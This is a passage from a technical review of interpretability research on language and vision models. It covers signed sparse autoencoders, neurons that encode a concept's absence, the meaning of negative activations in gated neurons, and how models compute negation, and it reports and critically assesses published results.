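For example, with scores of (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and k = 2, TopK returns (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK returns (3, −4, 0, 0). The −4 subtracts four times that feature's direction from the reconstruction. One feature in the paper's trained SAEs was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

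They trained SAEs with JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK on four models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, at two or more layers each. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. Its clearest advantage was in a test of removing spurious correlations from a classifier. The classifier is trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, or on similarly skewed product reviews. Researchers then set the SAE's features for the confounding trait to zero, and the score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that this achieves. AbsTopK scored highest in all eight published combinations of model and layer. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B it scored 0.35, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU.

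They also steered Qwen3-4B towards safer answers at the same layer. The model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, to 78.2 with TopK and to 80.6 with a labelled difference of means. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, to 75.2 with TopK and to 75.8 with the difference of means.

These gains are weaker evidence for concepts with natural opposites than they may seem. Each AbsTopK feature can point in two directions, so an SAE with the same number of features has twice as many directions available. That could lower its error even if no concept in the model had a natural opposite. Zhu and colleagues write that a feature's sign can encode a concept's "negation or semantic opposition", but a feature that separates "man" from "woman" might not respond to "not a man" as it does to "woman".

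### A gate and a scale for each end

AbsTopK keeps a fixed number of features for every token. The sign-aware gated SAE of Wieciech and colleagues instead learns how strong each feature's signal must be at each end. It starts by measuring the activation along the feature's direction d, and a gate then decides whether the feature is active:

t = d·(h − b)

gate = αt + β

| Condition | Value of the feature |
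|---|---|
| gate > δ⁺ | max(g⁺t + m, 0) |
| gate < −δ⁻ | −max(−g⁻t + m, 0) |
| anything between | 0 |

The SAE learns all the constants. The thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻ determine when each end becomes active, and the scales g⁺ and g⁻ determine how strongly it counts. With α = 1, β = 0, m = 0, δ⁺ = 1, δ⁻ = 2, g⁺ = 1 and g⁻ = 0.5, a measurement of 1.5 gives a value of 1.5, −1.5 gives 0 because it doesn't reach the negative threshold, and −3 gives −1.5. Simpler SAEs have a known flaw of underestimating active features. This formula avoids it by not subtracting the thresholds from the feature's value.

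Wieciech and colleagues compared this design, with 16,384 features, to a non-negative gated SAE with 32,768. They used activations from the middle of two models, and an average of 64 SAE features were active per token. R² is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs, and dead features never become active.

| Model | Activations from | Change in R² | Change in share of dead features |
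|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | MLP output | +0.016 | −0.74 |
| Pythia-1B | Attention output | −0.008 | −0.35 |
| Pythia-1B | Residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.54 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MLP output | +0.022 | −0.82 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Attention output | −0.007 | −0.62 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Residual stream | −0.001 | −0.41 |

Half as many signed features reconstructed the activations about as well as unsigned ones, and far fewer of them were dead. But the full-width signed version became unstable when trained on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, and its R² fell as low as −4.3. This didn't happen in runs that periodically reset the thresholds of dead features.

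Separate gates and scales turned out to be unnecessary. A second threshold doesn't let the SAE represent anything more, because the gate already has its own constant, β. For example, thresholds of 1 and 2 with β = 0 are equivalent to a single threshold of 1.5 with β = 0.5. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, a version with one threshold and one scale had an R² of 0.719, compared with 0.717 for the original. Wieciech and colleagues now recommend the simpler version.

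They also checked whether the two ends of a feature have opposite meanings. Two language models read unlabelled passages that activated each end of 150 features and classified the relation between the ends. The models gave the same classification for 135 features and classified only two of those as coherent opposites. They classified the ends as unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for randomly paired features, 59% for AbsTopK features and 63% for near-opposite pairs from a non-negative SAE. The models agreed with each other only moderately, but both correctly classified all four clear opposites included as a check.

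Suppose two concepts never occur together and their directions have a cosine of c, which is zero or negative. A single signed feature that represents both must lose at least a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This minimum loss is zero for exact opposites and half for directions at right angles. An SAE with few spare features may still have a lower overall error if unrelated concepts share one.

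The two ends of a signed feature have opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues pushed each feature to a strongly positive and a strongly negative value and compared the resulting changes in next-word probabilities. On their scale, 1 means the two changes are exact opposites, and a negative score means they are similar. The signed features averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way mostly disrupted the output. A negative value on a signed feature therefore has its own effects, but in most cases it is not evidence against whatever the positive end represents.

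### A contrary result on real activations

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared TopK and AbsTopK under the same training procedure. They tested whether SAEs are identifiable, meaning that separate training runs recover nearly the same features and feature values. To get the agreement scores below, they matched features across runs and averaged the absolute cosines between the matched features' directions.

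| Activations | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Agreement, TopK | Agreement, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK reconstructed the synthetic activations much better than TopK, which is unsurprising because the researchers had built them from concepts with both positive and negative values. On the real activations, its error was 7–8% higher than TopK's. It also did worse at removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M (0.330 against 0.381), the test on which Zhu and colleagues had found its most consistent advantage. Nelson and colleagues note that this test sets features to zero, which may favour TopK because zero clearly means "absence" for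 a TopK feature but is the middle of the scale for a signed one.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may explain the conflict with the earlier results. The two studies also used different models, numbers of features and levels of sparsity. In a third comparison, Wieciech and colleagues found that AbsTopK had an R² of 0.666 on Pythia-1B's MLP output, below both the non-negative gated SAE (0.711) and their own signed design (0.741). Their AbsTopK had a different type of encoder, so the sign rule isn't the only possible cause of that gap.

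With the same directions and the best choice of feature values, a signed SAE can never reconstruct worse than a non-negative one, because every non-negative set of values is also a permissible signed set. AbsTopK's higher error must therefore come from imperfect training or from an encoder that chooses poor values, so it doesn't establish that real concepts are mostly one-sided. Nelson and colleagues also trained a signed SAE with an encoder that refines its values in five steps and a penalty on overlapping directions. On Pythia-160M its error was 0.148, below TopK's 0.166. They didn't give TopK the same encoder, so this doesn't establish an advantage for signed features. Agreement between runs also fell to 0.797.

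AbsTopK's greater stability is useful to anyone who wants reproducible features. It isn't evidence that those features match the model's concepts, because the same rule constrains every run and can produce the same distortion each time.

### Separating the model's structure from the tool's

The share of features that use both signs depends heavily on the SAE. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, Wieciech and colleagues found enough activity to measure both ends of 8% of the features in a sign-aware gated SAE, compared with 100% in AbsTopK. Each SAE had 16,384 features. Because the activations were the same, we can't take either figure as the share of two-ended concepts in the model.

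The choice of rule also affects what an SAE can reveal about a text with evidence on both sides. If positive and negative sentiment have exactly opposite directions, a review whose praise adds 3d and whose criticism subtracts 2d has an activation of d. This activation contains only the balance, so no SAE can recover the two amounts from it alone. A non-negative SAE would return 1 for the positive feature and 0 for the negative one. These features are the two halves of one signed score rather than separate measures of support and opposition, and their sum is only the size of the balance.

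The result is different if the directions aren't exact opposites. Let praise be (1, 0) and criticism (−0.6, 0.8), so that a review with one unit of each has an activation of (0.4, 0.8). Two non-negative features can take the value 1 each and reconstruct it perfectly. The single signed feature that best fits praise and criticism points along (0.89, −0.45), and its values are as follows:

| Text | Two non-negative features | One signed feature |
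|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 and 0 | 0.89 |
| Criticism | 0 and 1 | −0.89 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A single signed feature can't represent praise and criticism at the same time, so it gives the mixed review the same value as a train timetable, which contains neither. A signed SAE could avoid this by learning praise and criticism as two features, since its activation rule allows them to share one feature but doesn't require it.

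Non-negative SAEs can miss mixed reviews too. Dorrell shows that when features are plentiful, training favours a dedicated feature for a recurring combination over two features that are active together. In the example, a single feature pointing along (0.4, 0.8) would need a value of only 0.89, whereas the values of the praise and criticism features total 2. Those two features could then both be 0 on reviews that contain praise and criticism.

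A fair comparison would train signed and non-negative SAEs on the same activations, with the same encoder, the same average number of active features and several runs of each. The non-negative SAE should have twice as many features, so that both have the same number of directions available. The researchers would then test them on texts with praise, criticism, both and neither. The two accounts of the model predict different results:

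| Measurement | One signed axis | Separate directions for praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the two non-negative features | Exactly opposite | Some other angle |
| Non-negative features on mixed texts | At most one active | Both active, or a third feature for the mixture |
| Signed SAE | One feature that uses both signs | Two features, or one with a larger error |

The angle between two features' directions is more informative than the number of features. A non-negative SAE usually needs two features to represent a two-ended axis, but the non-negativity constraint doesn't force their directions to be opposite. Separate features for praise and criticism are stronger evidence that the model represents the two separately when they come from a signed SAE, which could have merged them into one feature.

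The comparison also needs a control with a known answer. Researchers could add an artificial signed axis to one copy of the activations and two directions that aren't opposite to another, then check whether the SAE results distinguish the copies. If they don't, the SAE results for sentiment can't show which structure the model uses.

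## Neurons that signal the absence of a concept

Some neurons in a model's MLP layers respond more strongly when a concept is absent. A neuron that helps an image model recognise Irish setters, for example, may have a higher value when the picture contains no sign of a spaniel, so evidence against a spaniel counts as evidence for a setter. Because the model itself computes these values, researchers don't have to work out which of the neurons' properties come from the tool, as they do with SAE features, which come from a second network.

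### How a neuron can respond to something missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's value:

value(input with the concept) < value(same input without it)

The definition is relative to an input, since a concept might lower the neuron's value in one picture and leave it unchanged in another.

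A network needs two things to build such a neuron. One is a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept. The other is a positive source, such as a second concept, without which the neuron would never rise above zero. For example:

value = max(3 × setter fur − 2 × spaniel snout, 0)

If each detector returns 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise, setter fur alone gives 3, and setter fur with a spaniel snout gives 1.

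Hesse and colleagues' first test case comes from fruit flies, which have neurons that respond to rightward motion only if there is no leftward motion. This helps the fly to tell something passing by from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once. The researchers built a small network by hand that does the same with pairs of video frames. Its first layer has one detector for each direction of motion. The first output combines the detectors with weights of 1 and −1, and the second uses 0.5 and 0.5. If each detector returns 1 for its own direction, the outputs are:

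| Motion | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Both directions | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Leftward only | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The first output is the balance of evidence for rightward motion, and the second is half the total evidence. The first output is 0 for both a still scene and motion in both directions, so only the second distinguishes them.

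### Why common methods miss it

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For a clip with only rightward motion, leftward motion contributes −1 × 0 = 0 to the first output. An attribution map therefore shows the rightward motion but not that leftward motion would have lowered the output.

Feature visualisation, which looks for the inputs that most excite a neuron, also misses it, because those inputs contain no leftward motion. In the hand-built network, both methods explained the second output correctly but showed only rightward motion for the first.

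Hesse and colleagues propose a small change to each method. Non-target attribution explains the score for one class on inputs from other classes. For example, a spaniel's snout rarely appears in photos of setters, but in a photo of a spaniel it contributes negatively to the "setter" score. In the motion example, the clip with both directions has contributions of 1 and −1, so the attribution reveals the leftward motion.

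The modified feature visualisation looks for the input that gives the lowest value instead of the highest. For the first output, this is leftward motion, with a value of −1. The second output never falls below 0, which correctly indicates that neither direction inhibits it. Researchers have to read the neuron's value before the activation function is applied, because a function such as ReLU turns every negative number into 0.

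Neither method is conclusive by itself. Attributions can be noisy, so a negative one doesn't guarantee that the neuron encodes the concept's absence. A more direct test, based on the definition, is to add the concept and measure the change.

### Inserting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues ran this test on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier's output, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small square from another image into a random corner of each. The table gives the neurons' average values.

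| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average by 10% and the least activating patch by 68%. In ResNet-50, the reductions were 11% and 83%. Covering a corner of the image therefore can't explain most of the effect. The result for ViT-B/16, a transformer, is less clear. Its least activating patches had the largest effect, but even the most activating ones lowered the average slightly.

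To see how classifiers use these absences, the researchers looked at ResNet-50 neurons that matter for particular classes. A neuron that responded to border collies had its lowest values on patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Neurons often combined the presence of one class with the absence of a similar one. That makes sense for fine distinctions, because ruling out a Leonberger helps to identify a border collie much more than ruling out a car does. The published evidence for this pattern is only a few examples, so it is unclear how common it is.

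### A shortcut that relies on absence

An absence can also mislead a classifier. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured plasters often appear next to benign lesions, and a classifier may learn to detect the plasters. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

The usual remedy penalises the classifier during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" score. But the classifier's decision depends on the difference between two scores:

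probability of benign = sigmoid(benign score − malignant score)

Adding 2 to the benign score has the same effect as subtracting 2 from the malignant score. If the penalty covers only the patch's contribution to the benign score, the classifier can still use the patch as evidence against malignancy and its absence as evidence for malignancy. The researchers therefore also penalized the patch's contribution to the malignant score, which they measured with non-target attribution. The table shows the average accuracy for benign and malignant images.

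| Training | Patch on benign images | Patch on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty on benign score | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalty on both scores | 89% | 59% | 81% |

A classifier trained on images without patches also reached 81% in the last column, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their penalty removes the bias. The middle column suggests that some bias remains. With both penalties, the classifier recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. The table gives no score on these images for the classifier trained without patches, so we can't tell how much of that drop would have occurred anyway.

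### Inhibition, silence and evidence

A neuron with a value of 0 may be inactive because nothing relevant is present, or because one concept is suppressing it. The setter neuron shows the difference:

| Picture | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A street | 0 | 0 |
| A spaniel | −2 | 0 |
| A setter | 3 | 3 |
| A setter and a spaniel | 1 | 1 |

The street neither excites nor inhibits the neuron, while the spaniel inhibits it, but the output after ReLU is 0 for both. To tell them apart, a researcher can read the value before ReLU, or add the spaniel to a picture that already excites the neuron and check whether its activation drops. No effect on the neuron corresponds to no evidence about setters, while inhibition may be evidence against them.

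An older method, by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, describes neurons with logical expressions such as "dog and not car". Here, "not car" means that the regions where the neuron is active don't overlap with cars, which would also be true if cars had no effect on it. Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed "not" and compared them with random patches for the same neurons. In VGG19, the average value was 2.51 with the concept patches and 2.53 with the random ones. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The neurons were therefore unresponsive to these concepts, not inhibited by them.

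A concept can also inhibit a neuron without being evidence against what the neuron represents. In another experiment, a small network learned to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Its output for "green" acquired a negative weight for red pixels, although red pixels carried no information about the right answer. By the definition above, this output encodes the absence of red.

### Negative values in language models

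Most current language models don't use ReLU. They use smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input:

| Input | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 |

The input to this function is the neuron's pre-activation. A negative pre-activation still produces a small negative output, which is largest in magnitude for inputs slightly below −1 and shrinks toward zero as the input falls further. Many studies of neurons look only at large positive values, which made more sense when models used ReLU.

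Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use the negative range of pre-activations. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell curve, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. One control did the same to a random 1% of neurons. A second control used the neurons closest to a bell curve, and included enough of them (20–50%, depending on the model) to worsen predictions of ordinary text as much as the main intervention did.

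The researchers then gave each model pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and counted how often it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
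| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the negative values of a few neurons almost eliminated the models' ability to choose the grammatical sentence on this test. On a second, broader grammar test, the drop was only four to five percentage points. On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common sense, Llama lost about 4 points on average, compared with 11 in the matched control. The damage in these two models was concentrated in grammar. In Qwen, the selected neurons mattered less for grammar, and removing their negative values lowered the average on the other tests slightly more than the matched control did.

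Kong and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the negative outputs instead of setting them to zero. Doing this in 2% of neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.5 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. But reversing a value changes it twice as much as setting it to zero, so some of the additional damage may come from the size of the change.

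These negative values clearly carry information, but it doesn't seem to be evidence against a concept. In one neuron of Pythia 1.4B, the researchers looked for pairs of tokens with similar inputs and very different pre-activations. In eight of the ten most extreme pairs, which included "for" and "the", both tokens had negative values, one much lower than the other. The neuron distinguishes types of word by how far below zero their pre-activations fall. Treating every negative value as "not the concept" would erase that distinction.

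### The sign of a gated neuron

In many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, each neuron also has a second input. The neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a linear input u, and then adds a multiple of its fixed output vector w:

addition to the residual stream = SiLU(g) × u × w

The number SiLU(g) × u is the neuron's final activation, and it can be strongly negative. There are four combinations of signs:

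| Gate g | Linear input u | Final activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | Adds w |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | Adds −w |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | Adds −w, weakly |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | Adds w, weakly |

"Negative" can therefore describe either a neuron's gate or its final activation. Kong and colleagues' intervention on these models changed negative gates, as in the bottom two rows. The final activation can also be negative when the gate is positive, or open, as in the second row, and this is usually how a neuron strongly subtracts its output vector.

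*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L28 n2760) that raises the score for "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its final activation is negative. The neuron then adds −w, which points towards "John", so its negative activations are evidence for John.

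The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a convention, and it has meaning only together with the output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. For example, an activation of −2 with an output vector of (−1, 0) adds (2, 0), and so does an activation of 2 with an output vector of (1, 0).

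Comparing what a neuron detects with what it adds is more informative. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it removes some of it. Across 12 models, enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion. A depletion neuron can reduce support for a word the model was about to produce, as some attention heads do.

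A single neuron can signal both the presence and the absence of a concept. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts example texts by the four sign combinations of a neuron's gate and linear input. The paper describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards "again". On 68% of tokens, its gate was positive and its linear input negative, so it subtracted "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "instead" or "meanwhile". The neuron may suppress "again" where a competing adverb fits, although Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious connection and didn't test for one.

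On another 17% of tokens, both inputs were negative and the neuron added "again", most strongly where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". These activations reached only 1.58, while the neuron's full range was −5.12 to 3.48. A researcher who looked only at the extremes would have missed the cases where the neuron most clearly supports "again".

### Are a neuron's two signs opposites?

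Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) study each end of a neuron's range separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, so large negative activations matter as well as large positive ones. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

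That degree of sparsity may not be typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons per token, and the smallest had to keep 37.9%.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls each end a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages count each pole separately, so they don't measure how often a neuron's two poles are opposites. A neuron that responds to tax law at one end and birdsong at the other would count as two poles with one main job each.

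Shone and Dunlap's main result is that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This also leaves open whether a neuron's two signs have related meanings, because a neuron has only one sign at a time.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, wrote separate descriptions for the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that a neuron's two descriptions are often related, and highlight a neuron whose most negative activations occur on places such as Portland and Puget Sound, while its most positive ones occur on phrases such as "east coast". But they selected this example because it was interesting, and related descriptions need not be opposite. Wieciech and colleagues found that the two ends of signed SAE features rarely had opposite meanings. Neurons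 may differ from SAE features, but it would be unsafe to assume that a neuron's negative activations mean the opposite of its positive ones.

As with those features, opposite effects on the output don't imply opposite meanings. The vocabulary has thousands of words, so the words that w raises most and the words that −w raises most can belong to unrelated subjects.

Even the neuron for the two coasts has only one signed value, so a sentence about flying from Seattle to Boston might bring it as close to zero as a sentence about neither coast. To check whether the model still represents both places, a researcher would have to look for other neurons that respond to each.

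## How language models compute negation internally

A model that reads "not a gas" could represent the phrase as less of the concept "gas", or as something new, such as "solid". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the first, which they call suppression, the model raises the scores of animal words in general, then lowers those of amphibians. In the second, called construction, the model computes a representation of "not an amphibian" and combines it with "animal" to raise the scores of words like "dog".

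Suppression would lower the score of a probe for amphibians, whereas construction could leave that score unchanged and put the evidence against amphibians somewhere the probe doesn't measure.

### From "amphibian" to "dog"

Zhou and colleagues first traced the word "not". By layer 4, a linear classifier applied to the phrase's last token detected negation almost perfectly, so attention had already copied information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". They suggest that the activation there may be roughly a sum of "not" and "amphibian". But a sum can't be the whole computation, because "not" favours no particular animal, so adding it to "amphibian" doesn't by itself favour "dog".

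To find where the model combines the two, they disabled attention a few layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. Their method, attention sinking, lets that token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no information and gets attention by default. Applying it to the layers around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. A second method, which replaced attention outputs with those from the un-negated prompt, pointed to the same middle layers.

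They then applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at layers 10 to 18. They used another language model to judge whether the ten highest-scoring words were related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept, and whether the lowest-scoring words were related to Y.

| Hypothesis | Sign of it in the attention output | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | High scores for "solid" after "not gas", or "inland" after "not located near the ocean" | Over 80% |
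| Suppression | Low scores for "Europeans" and "europe" when Y is "Europe" | Over 30% |

Both signs were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is more prominent.

The evidence for both mechanisms is good, but I think their ranking is less certain. An example counted as construction if one related word appeared among ten tokens at any of nine layers, which gives ninety chances per prompt. Running the same annotation on prompts without "not" would show how many matches occur by accident. The count also ignores the size of each effect, so if an attention output lowered "frog" a great deal but lowered ten meaningless tokens slightly more, the example would count as having no suppression. The researchers read these outputs just before the answer, so "solid" may be a candidate for the next word and not a general representation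 of "not a gas".

In later layers, MLPs turn the result into specific answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one sparse autoencoder feature made "Windows" and ".exe" more likely outputs. The researchers checked about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features of this kind for eight of them.

### Attention heads that favour the un-negated answer

The models still often give the wrong answer to negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores that six open models gave to one right and one wrong answer for each prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. The models chose correctly on 92–97% of affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of negated ones.

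They also measured sensitivity, or how often adding "not" moves the two scores in the right direction. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 4 points without "not" and by 1 point with it. The model still prefers "frog", but negation has moved the difference 3 points towards "dog". Sensitivity was between 95% and 98%, so the models were responding to negation even when their answers didn't change.

The researchers attribute the errors to shortcut attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads make words associated with the concept more likely, such as "frog" for "amphibian", whether or not the prompt negates it. Sinking all attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. The layer was chosen because it worked best on these same prompts, so the improved figures are somewhat optimistic, and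 about a third of the answers were still wrong.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found a similar competition after instructions such as "do not mention X". Disabling attention heads one at a time showed that some raised the forbidden word's probability and others lowered it.

### Suppression with a favourite replacement

A later study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), gives suppression a larger role. Its dataset has 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Eight models repeated their original correct answer under negation in 37–71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. Few people would seriously ask the second question, so the models may have treated "not" as a slip in some of these cases.

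In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found three changes at the final token when negation succeeds. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A set of MLP neurons then promotes particular cities, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates within a category whatever the original answer was, so the model doesn't seem to derive the replacement from the answer it has to exclude. The model repeated the original answer more often when that answer was also the candidate these neurons promoted most.

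The researchers also doubled the change that negation causes in 256 of these neurons. The log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative by 1.06, so the difference between them moved 7.20 in favour of the alternative, even though the alternative had become less likely.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. "Not a gas" has natural replacements in "solid" and "liquid", but "not Madrid" has none, so a model has less to construct for "not Madrid". The models also differ. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average change caused by negation from the final token's activation. This raised the share of cases with the original answer from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3 12B, but the share stayed at about 20% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the layer used for the comparison.

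### What a probe for X measures in "not X"

Other experiments suggest that models store negation separately from the concept it applies to. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations on negated and affirmative sentences. They then added or subtracted this direction while six models translated other sentences. The translation gained or lost its negation and kept its other content in 60–100% of cases, depending on the model, the language and whether they were adding or removing negation. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues report features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike.

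Suppose an activation has one number each for gas, negation and solid, and a probe for gas reads only the gas number.

| Where the probe reads | Gas | Negation | Solid | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the word, in "a gas" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At the word, in "not a gas" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Just before the answer, after "not a gas" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

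At the word itself, the probe gives the denial the same score as the affirmation. Just before the answer, the denial's score is lower but still positive, which looks like weak evidence for gas. In both places, the probe ignores the numbers that contain the evidence against gas.

Training on negated examples doesn't fully solve this. To score "not a gas" below "a gas" at the word "gas", a linear probe needs a negative weight on the number that represents negation, but that weight would also lower its score for "not a chair". Negation should lower the score only when gas is what is being denied. This requires multiplying the number for negation by the number for gas, which later layers of the model can do but a linear probe can't, because it only computes a weighted sum. Truth probes that invert on negated statements in early layers may be reading activations from before this multiplication.

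Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, applied linear probes for 17 concepts to Llama-3.1-8B while prompts instructed it to avoid those concepts. With activations averaged over all tokens, the probes' scores were up to 0.63 higher than for prompts without the concept and approached those for a plain mention. At the last token, this gap peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers, whereas scores for a plain mention stayed high. The result fits the table's contrast between positions, but it is only indirect evidence about "not X", because an instruction to avoid knives differs from a statement that there are none.

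### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose that models do something equivalent to this multiplication when they judge a claim against a set of assumptions. Each sentence has a content, made up of a subject, verb and object, and a polarity p, which is +1 if it affirms the content and −1 if it denies it. For each assumption, the model is supposed to compute two values:

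m = 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same content, otherwise 0

ρ = p_assumption × p_claim

The relative polarity ρ is +1 when the two polarities agree and −1 when they disagree. The model then adds up m × ρ over all the assumptions. A result of +1 means the claim is true, −1 means it is false, and 0 means its truth is unknown. Take the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", which has a polarity of −1:

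| Claim | m | ρ | m × ρ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John did not visit PlaceA." | 1 | (−1)(−1) = 1 | 1 | True |
| "John visited PlaceA." | 1 | (−1)(1) = −1 | −1 | False |
| "John visited PlaceB." | 0 | (−1)(1) = −1 | 0 | Unknown |

The last two claims have the same relative polarity. The third is unknown because the assumption is about a different place, so m cancels the disagreement.

Doan and colleagues screened seven open models on this task, and only three scored above 85% on every test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "true" to almost everything. The researchers analysed two of those three, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. When the content matched, Qwen3-8B was 100% accurate and Phi-4 Mini was 93% accurate. When it didn't match, both correctly answered "unknown" in 98.9% of cases.

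A harder test used one assumption that matched the claim and two distractors that shared no subject, verb or object with it. The researchers added or removed a negation in one assumption and measured how this changed the score for "true" minus the score for "false".

| Model | Change in the matching assumption | Change in a distractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.29 | 0.39 | 37.0 |
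| Phi-4 Mini | 10.19 | 0.66 | 15.3 |

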